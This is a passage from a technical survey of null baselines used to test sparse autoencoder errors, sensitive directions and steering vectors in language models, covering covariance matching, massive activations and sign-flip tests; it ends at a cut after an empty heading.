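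### Noise that removes the original activation

Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier attempt to fix the isotropic baseline. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) started from a real activation and pushed it towards either another real activation or a random vector with matching mean and covariance. The output changed sooner when they pushed towards another real activation. They interpreted this as evidence that GPT-2 suppresses small random disturbances but responds to movement along features.

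In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured the same effect with 1,000 prompts. They pushed each activation in steps of 0.5 and recorded where the response rose most steeply. On average this happened after 41.1 steps towards a real activation and 52.5 towards a random one. Since the random vectors matched the covariance of real activations, the gap seemed to reflect some other property of real activations.

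The difficulty lies in the direction of the push. Let x be the original activation, t the target and D the distance between them. After a push of length α, the activation is

x + α(t − x)/D = (1 − α/D)x + (α/D)t.

The push replaces a fraction of the original activation with the same fraction of the target. In the experiment by Giglemiani and colleagues, the average distance to the target was about 40. At that distance, 41.1 steps remove about half of the original activation, and 52.5 steps remove about two-thirds. Much of the change in output may therefore come from losing information about the input.

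Lee and Heimersheim compared perturbations that subtract the original activation from another vector with differences between two vectors unrelated to the original. The first kind changed the output more, whether the other vector was real or random. An SAE direction does not generally subtract the current activation, so comparing it with perturbations that do would be unfair even if the covariances matched perfectly.

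The gap between real and random vectors also nearly vanished when neither perturbation subtracted the original activation. The subtraction cannot explain the gap by itself, because both of Heimersheim and Mendel's perturbations included it. Its effect must depend on what replaces the original activation, perhaps because a blend of two real activations is a different kind of input from a blend of one real activation and one random vector. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its results on sensitive directions.

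The new baseline has a weakness when applied to SAE errors. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from a widely used set of SAEs for Gemma 2 are about 10% shorter than the original activations. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction therefore removes some of the original, while perturbing it by the difference between two unrelated activations does not. SAE errors taken from other tokens and rescaled to the same length would be a closer match, because they would preserve the covariance of the errors and break only their connection to the current token.

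### Larger models

The reconstruction-error dispute concerned one small model from 2019. Engels and colleagues studied SAE errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map to predict the SAE's error on each activation from the activation itself. Depending on the SAE, the map explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vectors, and a similar fit explained 70–95% of the variance in their squared lengths.

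The errors are therefore systematic, in the sense that the activation predicts them, even if they do no more damage than realistic noise. The isotropic comparison did not separate the question of whether the errors are systematic from the question of whether they are unusually harmful. On Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added back either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error and measured how much of the lost performance each recovered. Both parts contributed to the damage roughly in proportion to their size, which suggests that no small, especially harmful component is responsible, although the experiment did not compare the errors with random noise.

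Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) returned to sensitive directions with a better-designed statistic in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotate an activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, until the change in a late layer passes a threshold. They do this for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two, using each direction's own threshold as its unit of measurement.

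An exponent p summarises the result. It is 2 if the network responds no more readily to the pure directions than to their mixtures, and larger if it responds more readily to the pure directions. If the network is equally sensitive to two directions, an even mixture of them needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone to pass the threshold, with the push measured by the sine of the angle. This is about 6% more at p = 2.42 and less than 1% more at p = 2.05.

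| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts that vary in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Averages of 30 differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal axes of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
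| Isotropic directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The three controls agree, although one is isotropic and another has the covariance of real activations. In GPT-2, the same two kinds of control gave very different results. They probably agree here because the statistic measures each direction in units of its own threshold. This cancels differences in overall sensitivity, which is mainly how the two controls differ. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but abandoned it because the most responsive directions changed the output up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive.

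The result for concept directions also held on five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. It supports a narrower version of the claim that had weakened in GPT-2: the network responds differently to some learned directions than to mixtures of them, even when those directions are not exceptionally powerful. The random pairs are still an imperfect match for the concept pairs. "He ran home" and "She ran home" differ by one word, whereas two random web texts differ in almost everything, so the two kinds of difference can have different covariances. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report preliminary evidence that some directions with a high exponent do not behave like features.

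Two directions matched for covariance can still differ in how much they disrupt the model. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compared the 15 axes along which activations varied most with the 15 along which the model's response curved most sharply. In a Qwen model, the average cosine between these two subspaces was .077, about what two random subspaces would give. A covariance-matched direction could therefore miss nearly all the directions to which this model is most sensitive. The controls that Raj matched by their effect on unrelated text address this problem.

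### When one axis holds almost all the variance

The earlier example's axis, with 30% of the variance, is modest for a language model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the leading principal axis in the middle layers of ten models held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The last column below shows the results of the earlier formula for these figures.

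| Model | Share of variance on the leading axis | Median cosine of a covariance-matched direction with that axis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | .72 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | .79 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | .96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | .97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | .97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | .999 |

The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values that a few coordinates take at a few token positions, often the first. These values depend little on the input. A normal distribution with the same covariance spreads the variance they create over every draw. In most of these models, nearly all covariance-matched directions therefore point along almost the same line, and a hundred of them provide little more information than one.

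Differences between real activations avoid part of this problem. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that in layers 6–15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the SAEs' reconstruction error. If the affected tokens are that rare, then more than 99.8% of the time neither of two random tokens is affected, and their difference contains no massive activation. Lee and Heimersheim saw little difference between real pairs and covariance-matched pairs at layer 6 of GPT-2, but results from the two kinds of pairs could differ where a handful of tokens dominates the covariance.

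These tokens also make the reconstruction-error comparison harder to repeat on other models. In the models that Delisle and Tan measured, SAEs reconstruct the leading axis so well that it contributes less than 0.3% of their total error. Noise with the covariance of the activations would be a poor match for that error, because it would put most of its length along the leading axis, where the real error has almost none.

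The leading axis can hide poor reconstruction too. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that axis unexplained. Removing the axis before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards reduced the damage to the models' predictions from replacing hidden states with reconstructions by up to 44%.

Reblitz-Richardson showed how these conditions affect a significance test of whether a direction of interest, such as the one for refusing a request, lies within a "moral subspace", the three-dimensional span of directions built from moral contrasts. The test statistic is the length of the unit direction's projection onto the subspace, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Covariance-matched directions provided the null distribution.

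The 95th percentile of that distribution was .92 on Qwen2.5-7B and .36 on Llama-3.1-8B. Isotropic directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically score about √(3/3584), or .03. A direction would have to lie almost entirely within the moral subspace to count as unusual on Qwen, and few real directions could meet that threshold.

A few coordinates caused the problem. A single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen and 32% in Llama, compared with 1.4% for the largest coordinate in OLMo-3, a model without the problem. The participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a set of activations occupies, was 1.0 in Qwen and 1.5 in Llama, against 43 in OLMo-3. Activations can be nearly one-dimensional even when no single coordinate accounts for all the variance, because several large coordinates can vary together.

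The same huge coordinates also distort the directions under study. On Qwen, the directions for "ethics" and "moral" had an absolute cosine of .90. That would be more than 50 standard deviations from zero under an isotropic null, but unremarkable under a covariance-matched one, where 5% of pairs exceeded .995. The isotropic test would reject a null hypothesis that was implausible to begin with, and the covariance-matched test would have almost no power. Neither test could show whether the two directions share anything beyond these coordinates.

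### A positive control below its null

If the refusal direction scores below the null distribution's 95th percentile, a researcher might conclude that refusal has nothing to do with morality, when the test may only lack the power to detect a relationship. To check for this, Reblitz-Richardson tested directions that should score high, holding out one moral direction and measuring how much of it falls within the span of the others.

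On OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last token before the model's answer, the held-out moral directions scored between .40 and .47, below the 95th percentile for covariance-matched directions (.557). Since directions known to be moral failed the test at that token, another direction's failure there is not evidence about its content.

The activations at this token occupy few dimensions. Massive activations did not cause this in this case, since the largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance. The participation ratio determines the approximate average squared cosine under the null distribution. Let z and z′ be two independent draws from a distribution with variances λᵢ along its principal axes. The average of (z·z′)² is Σλᵢ², and the average squared length of each draw is Σλᵢ. The average squared cosine is therefore roughly Σλᵢ²/(Σλᵢ)², which is 1 divided by the participation ratio.

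The rule of thumb for a three-dimensional subspace is √(3/PR), where PR is the participation ratio. Here PR was 14.7, which gives .45. The held-out moral directions thus scored about as high as a typical random direction. Drawing more random directions would not help, because the overlap comes from the activations.

A low participation ratio is a warning sign but is not conclusive. GPT-OSS-20B had a similarly low ratio at the equivalent token, yet its moral directions scored .53, above the 95th percentile of .48. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the positive control as the deciding check.

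Crowded spaces also affect claims that two directions are unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions for refusing and for making a moral judgement at the same token. On OLMo-3 their absolute cosine was below .10, while the 95th percentile for random pairs was .41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets such low cosines as a sign that the model actively separates the two. But if the null distribution is roughly normal, more than a third of random pairs would also fall below .10. On Qwen the cosine was .32, larger than most random pairs would give. These figures are compatible with the two directions having no special relationship.

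A claim of separation needs a lower-tail test, and neuroscientists have used covariance matching to build one. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* tested whether neurons use separate dimensions to prepare and carry out a movement. Unrelated patterns might be nearly perpendicular anyway in a space with one dimension per neuron, so the study drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the neurons' covariance and measured how much they overlapped. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* drew 1,000 such subspaces and calculated the p-value as the share that overlapped less than the real ones.

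Covariance matching makes the random directions overlap more, so similarity is harder to establish and separation is easier. With massive activations, separation can become too easy to establish, because almost any direction without the huge coordinates, whatever it represents, will overlap less with the others than the covariance-matched draws do.

### Standardisation and its limits

Reblitz-Richardson's main fix for massive activations is to standardise each coordinate, dividing it by its standard deviation, before computing either the directions or the null distribution. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and 999 others have a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate accounts for 10,000/10,999, or 91%, of the variance. After standardisation it accounts for 0.1%, like every other coordinate.

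Standardisation raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 on Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 on Llama. On OLMo-3, which needed little correction, the ratio rose from 43 to 94, and Reblitz-Richardson reports the same conclusion before and after. This agreement suggests that standardisation is sound on ordinary activations, but it cannot show that standardisation gives the right answer on the models that need it.

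The choice of tokens also matters. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first token of each text cut the leading axis's share of the variance from 97% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Reblitz-Richardson found that Llama's largest coordinate dominates in the body of a request but not at the last token before the answer. At that last token, the 95th percentile of the null distribution was .148, and standardisation lowered it only to .114. A covariance matrix estimated from all tokens would have made the problem at that token look much worse than it was.

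Standardisation removes all differences in variance between coordinates, including any that are meaningful. If a network encodes a concept by varying a few coordinates strongly, dividing by their standard deviations weakens the concept along with the artefact. The result also depends on the coordinate system, since rotating the activations before standardising them would change the cosines.

The alternative is to delete the offending coordinates and leave the others as they are. Reblitz-Richardson removed every coordinate that held more than 5% of the variance, and compared the refusal direction's overlap with the moral subspace to that of control directions:

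| Repair | Refusal direction | Control directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise every coordinate | .20 | .10 |
| Delete the dominant coordinates | .21 | .45–.55 |

The refusal direction overlaps with morality twice as much as the controls do after standardisation, but less than half as much as the controls do after deletion. Its own score hardly changes, so the two conclusions differ only because the repairs change the controls' scores. The two repairs produced the same discrepancy on Llama.

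Reporting only the favourable repair would make either conclusion look well supported. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the activations in such a case are too degenerate for any adjustment of the null distribution to fix the test, and recommends measuring at another token position or with another prompt format. At the last token before the answer, no coordinate exceeds the 5% limit, so none needs to be deleted. But that position has the low participation ratio that kept OLMo-3's moral directions from passing their own test, so a researcher who measures there has to run the positive control again.

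## Steering vectors rebuilt from shuffled labels or flipped signs

One way to test a steering vector is to swap the labels of its examples at random and rerun the procedure that produced it. This gives a closer comparison than random directions, even covariance-matched ones, because those do not come from that procedure. It tests whether the labels matter, but only if the labelled examples do not differ consistently in some other way. The rebuilt vectors can also resemble the original so closely that the test has little power.

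### From contrast pairs to a null distribution

Researchers usually build a steering vector from contrast pairs. In the multiple-choice format that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses, both members of a pair share a prompt, but the first ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the second with the answer that does not. The answers are letters, "(A)" or "(B)", and the researcher records the hidden state at the letter. Subtracting the second hidden state from the first gives dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ for pair i. In contrastive activation addition, the steering vector is the average of all n differences.

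To build a null distribution, the researcher gives each pair a random sign εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and averages again:

v* = (1/n)Σεᵢdᵢ

Multiplying a pair's difference by −1 is the same as swapping its two labels, so sign-randomised and label-shuffled directions are equivalent when the labels come in pairs. The researcher rescales v*, the vector rebuilt with random signs, adds it to the hidden states during a run, and records how much the behaviour changes. Repeating this with new signs gives a set of effects to compare with the real vector's effect.

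Ordinary sign-flip tests, such as those in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, use differences that are single numbers. Each difference used to build a steering vector has thousands of coordinates, and every new set of signs requires another run of the model.

A sign-flip test is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, each difference dᵢ is as likely as −dᵢ, regardless of the other pairs. If this holds, the real vector is one more draw from the distribution of flipped vectors. Rescaling doesn't affect this if the researcher applies the same rule to the real and flipped vectors. When several pairs paraphrase the same question, their differences depend on one another, so the researcher should flip them together.

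### When all pairs share an irrelevant difference

The condition fails if the two members of a pair always differ in some way that has nothing to do with the concept. *SteerCheck* tests a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In the pairs used to build this vector, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative answer with "Yes". Every dᵢ therefore contains the difference between "No" and "Yes" with the same sign, even if the model has no concept of sycophancy. *SteerCheck* acknowledges that this fixed order prevents an exact test of whether the meaning of the labels matters.

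A difference shared by all pairs can make false positives almost certain. Suppose 128 pair differences each consist of a constant "No" part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3 in a random direction that varies by pair. Averaging leaves the constant part intact and shrinks the rest to a length of about 3/√128, or 0.27, so the real vector has a cosine of about .97 with the "No" direction. Only 5% of sign-randomised vectors have a cosine above .48 with it, and nearly all of a vector's signs would have to agree for it to reach .97. If moving towards "No" raises the behaviour score, the real vector will outscore practically all the sign-randomised ones, even though the concept contributes nothing to the score.

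Differences in length or template cause the same problem. If truthful answers tend to be longer, the vector will contain whatever the model encodes about length. If every positive prompt starts with an instruction to be honest and no negative prompt does, the vector will contain whatever the model encodes about the words in that instruction.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, measured how much a constant assignment of answer letters can matter. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built the steering vectors with taboo always listed as A, normal as B and expected as C, then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters at test time. A vector's effect should move with the label if it encodes the social judgement, but stay with the letter if it encodes the answer letter.

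| Labels on A, B and C at test time | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

These averages cover four models and three kinds of contrast, with the effects of random vectors of the same length subtracted. Under two of the new assignments, the vectors pushed the models away from the intended label. Neither random directions nor sign flips would have revealed this with the original letters, because random directions don't favour particular letters and flipping a pair reverses its letter difference along with its label.

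The contamination varied by task and model. On a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the average effect followed the labels under all five reassignments. A broader test on NormBank also varied the letters themselves and the order of the options. In that test, the effect tended to follow the labels in a Qwen model and the letters in the other three models.

Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by building vectors under all six letter assignments and averaging them. In the broader test, the original vectors' effect had followed the letter more than the label by 0.58 on average, whereas the balanced vectors' effect followed the label more than the letter by 0.96. The balanced vectors had a larger effect than the original ones when the models answered in words (3.91 against 2.85) but a smaller effect under the original letters (1.26 against 4.62), so a researcher who tested only those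 letters would have preferred the contaminated original vectors.

Researchers can also prevent some constant differences when they write the pairs. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes prompts with ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and a second version that reassigns the translations among the examples. Both versions contain the same words and differ only in which translation goes with which word. The paper uses the reassigned prompts as a starting point for steering, but contrast pairs made this way would have the same vocabulary and nearly the same length.

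### Matching the dose

Rebuilt vectors also need a dose comparable to the original's, measured by KL divergence on unrelated text. Matching their lengths does not ensure this, because the divergence, κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv, depends on the output's sensitivity to the direction (vᵀFv) as well as on the length c.

*SteerCheck* fixes κ instead, which requires a push of size c = √(2κ/vᵀFv). If ∇s is the gradient of the behaviour score, the change in the score is about c·vᵀ∇s, or

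Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

At a fixed dose, the effect therefore depends on how well the direction raises the score relative to the disruption it causes elsewhere.

Suppose two directions both raise the score by 1 per unit of length, but vᵀFv is 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. At length 0.2, both raise the score by 0.2, but the KL divergence is 0.08 for the first and 0.005 for the second. The second direction reaches a KL divergence of 0.08 at length 0.8, where it raises the score by 0.8. Comparing the two at equal length would therefore miss a fourfold difference in how much they raise the score at equal KL divergence.

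*SteerCheck* adjusts every direction until its KL divergence on neutral prompts, measured over 16 tokens, is between .09 and .11. The search never uses the behaviour score. The directions are matched only for neutral prompts and 16 tokens. *SteerCheck* also found that the effect per unit of √κ changes with the dose, so a result at one dose may not hold at another.

### The real vector against 960 others

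The main experiment in *SteerCheck* steers Qwen3-14B at layer 28 with the anti-sycophancy vector. It compares this vector with 320 directions from each of three families: isotropic directions, directions from the span of the eight axes along which activations vary most (the PCA subspace), and sign-randomised directions. An earlier trial used 100 directions per family, which was too few to reach the preregistered threshold of .01, because with three comparisons the corrected p-value could not fall below 3/101, or about .03.

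The real vector raised the score by 4.232 on average.

| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that matched or exceeded the real vector | Holm-corrected p | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Share with cosine of at least .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | .014 | 0% |
| PCA subspace | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | .338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | .01558 | .577 | 25.3% |

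The vector passed against isotropic and PCA-subspace directions but narrowly failed against sign-randomised ones. Four of the 320 sign-randomised directions had a larger effect than the real vector, which gives p = 5/321. It would have passed if only two had. The estimated share of sign-randomised directions with a larger effect is about 1.25%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so another 320 draws could easily have produced a pass. At the more common threshold of .05, the vector would have passed all three comparisons.

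The preregistered criterion also required the vector to limit adverse effects on the items it affected worst. The test statistic was the seventh-lowest effect among 128 items, roughly the fifth percentile. Its value was −1.5, so at least seven items moved in the wrong direction by 1.5 or more. The vector failed this part against all three families, with corrected p-values from .79 to .97. *SteerCheck* had not measured the power of this part of the test, and treats the overall result as a failure to establish specificity rather than evidence that the vector lacks it.

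The result against sign-randomised directions is hard to interpret. The pass at the .05 level may be spurious, because the fixed "No" and "Yes" could make the test reject too often, and the failure at .01 may only reflect low power.

### Why flipped directions resemble the original

The cosines between the sign-randomised directions in *SteerCheck* and the real vector are spread almost evenly between −1 and 1. An exactly even spread would have a standard deviation of .577, the same as the measured value, and 25% of the cosines would be at least .5. The flips preserve much of the real vector's orientation, although the cosines average zero. *SteerCheck* calls this "alignment leakage", but "retained similarity" is a more direct description.

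To calculate the size of the spread, let u be the unit vector along the real average, and let pᵢ = dᵢᵀu be the component of pair i's difference along u.

1. The part of v* along u is (1/n)Σεᵢpᵢ. The signs are independent and average zero, so its standard deviation is rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the square root of the average square.
2. The average squared length of v* is (1/n²)Σ‖dᵢ‖², because the products of different pairs' signs also average zero. The typical length of v* is therefore rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n.
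3. The cosine is the part along u divided by the length. The factors of √n cancel, so the standard deviation of the cosine is about

A = rms(pᵢ)/rms(‖dᵢ‖)

A² is the share of the pair differences' total squared length that lies along their average direction. In the example where each difference has a constant part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 3, A is about 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32. Adding more pairs of the same kind hardly changes A. It shortens the average of the randomly flipped differences, but rescaling restores that average's length, and its direction is no more random than before.

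In the limiting case, every pair difference dᵢ equals the same vector d. The flipped average is then a multiple of d, so rescaling it gives either the real direction or its exact opposite. This makes A = 1 and the p-value about one half, however many pairs the researcher collects. The test therefore has no power to detect that the labels are consistent, even though they could hardly be more so.

Rescaling discards the evidence contained in a vector's length. With 11 identical pairs, there are 2,048 sets of signs, and only the original set gives a vector of full length in the original direction. A test on the raw length along d would therefore give p = 1/2048. After rescaling, about half of the flipped vectors tie with the real one. A researcher who only wants to know whether the labels relate consistently to the hidden states can test the unscaled average, which needs no steering runs.

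For the vector in the main experiment, A was .606, close to the measured .577. *SteerCheck* also simulated 4,000 sign-randomised directions in each of 21 settings (three sets of contrast pairs at seven layers each). The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from .440 to .921, and A predicted it with a correlation of .979. The models came from two related Qwen series, so results may differ for other models. Both A and the full set of cosines can be calculated from stored activations, and *SteerCheck* recommends reporting them alongside any p-value from sign flips.

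*SteerCheck* points out that retained similarity limits the test's power but not its validity. If each difference is as likely as its negative, the false-positive rate is correct whatever the cosines are. If that symmetry fails, a low A does not restore it.

### How the effect rises with similarity

*SteerCheck* grouped all 960 directions by their cosine with the real vector and averaged their effects.

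| Average cosine with the real vector | Number of directions | Average effect | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| .00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| .12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| .30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| .49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| .69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| .90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |

Directions unrelated to the steering vector also raised the score. Isotropic directions had 26.5% of the vector's effect on average, so about a quarter of the apparent success does not depend on the concept. But the sign clearly matters, since subtracting the real vector instead of adding it lowered the score by 3.90, which a general disruption of the model would not explain.

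A direction with a cosine of .30 to the real vector already gives 73% of its effect. A direction can therefore be far from the real vector and still produce most of its effect, which makes it hard to show that the real vector is unique. Sampling isotropic directions cannot reveal this because almost all of them have cosines close to zero. The four sign-randomised directions that outperformed the real vector had cosines between .80 and .93.

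The profile covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. It also pools three families that differ in more than cosine. Within the sign-randomised family alone, however, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was .94.

To measure power more directly, *SteerCheck* built directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score. An earlier version of the test, with 100 directions per family, reliably detected a cosine of .20 but not .15. The real vector's cosine was .154, close to the point where the test would usually miss it.

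### What the vector did when the user was right

Other experiments in *SteerCheck* bear on the "No" and "Yes" problem without a null distribution. One presents 64 facts twice, once with a user who is wrong and once with a user who is right. A vector for factual accuracy should raise the score when the user is wrong and not lower it when the user is right. On Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with two scoring methods each, the vectors raised the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right.

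*SteerCheck* describes this as consistent with general opposition to the user. A vector that mostly encodes "No" would produce the same pattern. The free-form answers were less one-sided. Human raters found that the DeepSeek vector raised the share of factually correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points without significantly lowering it for correct users. The gain on Qwen was under 2 points and not significant.

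The vectors also transferred poorly. With new contrast pairs and 1,024 new test statements, the Qwen vector still shifted the score in the intended direction, but accuracy did not improve significantly on Qwen, DeepSeek or Gemma. The p-value for Qwen against sign-randomised directions was .18, or .15 when the comparison included only sign patterns roughly balanced across templates and across true and false statements.

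### Positive controls and small biases

*SteerCheck* also ran the whole procedure on positive controls, vectors that were expected to pass. A vector for switching from English to French passed on both Qwen and DeepSeek, whether measured by the average or by the worst-affected items. A vector for making text less toxic passed on DeepSeek but not on Qwen. Each test used 512 items and 999 directions per family.

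In these tests, however, each block of 16 pairs received exactly eight positive and eight negative signs. Like the balanced permutations described earlier, these sign flips do not form a group, so the usual guarantee does not apply to their p-values.

Balanced signs also remove much of the retained similarity. If all the pairs in a block have the same pᵢ, the eight positive terms cancel the eight negative ones exactly, whereas independent signs usually leave a remainder. The positive controls were therefore compared with flipped directions that were easier to distinguish from the original than those used for the anti-sycophancy vector. Their success does not show that a good vector would outperform independently flipped ones. *SteerCheck* cautions that its measurements of retained similarity don't apply to the balanced design.

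None of the three passes survived a sensitivity analysis at Γ = 1.10. *SteerCheck* does not define Γ, but in standard usage, from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's work on observational studies, it limits how far the odds within a pair may depart from even. At Γ = 1, each sign is as likely as its opposite. At Γ = 1.10, one sign may be up to 1.10 times as likely as the other, so each sign's probability can be anywhere from 47.6% to 52.4%. The analysis finds the largest p-value that any bias within this limit could produce.

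Small biases matter because they accumulate over pairs. In an ordinary sign-flip test on 128 differences of equal size, if each sign is positive with probability .524, the average shifts by about half of its standard deviation, and a p-value of .001 becomes about .005. Holm's method with three comparisons can raise this to .016, above the threshold of .01. With 999 draws, the smallest possible p-value before these adjustments is .001, so in this example even a vector that outperformed every flipped copy would fail.

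The passes therefore depend on near-perfect symmetry within pairs. The anti-sycophancy pairs depart from this symmetry far more than Γ = 1.10 allows, because "No" always had the positive label.

### Shuffled directions that average out

Raj reports what looks like a much clearer result. The experiments cover seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept correction, on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj fixes 109 combinations of behaviour, layer and steering strength before testing, and measures how much probability shifts to the intended answer.

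The real vectors shifted it by .124 on average. The average shift was about .001 for both random directions of the same length and label-shuffled directions, and about .003 for random directions matched on off-target KL divergence. Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions.

These averages would be close to zero even if individual shuffled directions had large effects. Flipping every sign turns v* into −v*, which is equally likely, so the average cancels if steering along −v* roughly reverses the effect of v*. The 109 combinations also include steering both towards and away from each behaviour, so a general disturbance that always raises the score helps in one case and hurts in the other.

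*SteerCheck* shows that two families of directions can have similar average effects but different 95th percentiles. Its isotropic directions had an average effect of 1.1. The effect profile implies an average of about 1.2 when cosines are spread evenly between −1 and 1, as they nearly are for the sign-randomised directions. The 95th percentile was 2.3 for the isotropic directions and 4.1 for the sign-randomised ones.

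Raj also gives the share of combinations in which the real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of each null distribution, which is more informative:

| Model | Random, same length | Label-shuffled, same length | Random, same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 53.1% | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
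| All 109 combinations | 96.3% | 72.5% | 84.4% |

Shuffled directions were the strongest baseline overall, as in *SteerCheck*. In almost half of the combinations on Llama 3.1, the real vector did not exceed the shuffled directions' 97.5th percentile. Random directions were also a stronger baseline when matched on KL divergence than when matched on length, which supports the argument for matching doses. Raj did not match the shuffled directions on KL divergence, so some of them may have had weaker or stronger doses than the real vector.

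Each null distribution contains only 20 directions, so its 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest values under the usual interpolation. A vector with no special status would exceed that percentile roughly 5% to 10% of the time (between 1/21 and 2/21), rather than 2.5%. Raj therefore presents the percentages as descriptive. The 72.5% is still far above chance, although the 109 combinations are not independent because many share a model, a behaviour and a steering vector.

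### Shuffling labels with many values

Sign flips work for labels with two values. *What Would Falsify It?* needs a different shuffle because its variable can be any of several answer options. The study tests whether models draw on the cause of an answer when they explain it. Its prompts state that an expert has endorsed a wrong option. In three models, this cue made that option 64 to 68 percentage points more common, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the cue.

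The study uses least squares across questions to fit one vector β for each option the expert might name. If the expert names option B in one version of a question and D in the other, the difference between the two hidden states should be about β_D − β_B. The study then erases the hidden state's component along the fitted direction and measures how far the start of the explanation shifts, relative to the shift from changing the cue itself.

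On Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction produced 0.28% of that shift. The effect was tiny but statistically significant, and it exceeded the effect of covariance-matched directions on all three random seeds. However, directions refitted after shuffling the labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The study required this share to be reliably below 50%, so the claim failed. With only the covariance-matched control, the effect would have looked specific to the cue.

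The shuffle draws a new random relabelling of all the options in the dataset for each question, so it does not preserve which pairs of options are compared. In the real data, some pairs are compared often and others never, partly because not every question has the same number of options. The shuffled data contain three to four times as many distinct pairs. Real and shuffled labels are therefore not exchangeable, even if the hidden states contain no information about the cue.

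*What Would Falsify It?* checked whether shuffling left some options unconnected, which could have weakened the comparison. Least squares can estimate the difference between two options only if a chain of comparisons connects them. All the options were connected in each of 200 shuffles of every training set, so missing comparisons did not handicap the shuffled directions. The difference in structure remains, and the study describes its shuffle as a stress test rather than a way to isolate the cue's identity.

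Dose is also a problem here, because even with unit vectors, the amount an erasure removes depends on how far the hidden state extends along the erased direction. On Llama-3.2-3B, erasing shuffled directions typically removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as erasing the real one, so dose does not explain that failure. Erasing covariance-matched directions removed about 1.9 times as much.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the study's criterion when the researcher replaced the component with its value under the other cue instead of erasing it. But the replacement was about three times as large along the real direction as along shuffled directions, and 12 times as large as along covariance-matched ones. *What Would Falsify It?* reports the pass but does not treat it as clean evidence that the model's explanation uses the cue.

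### Why the studies may differ

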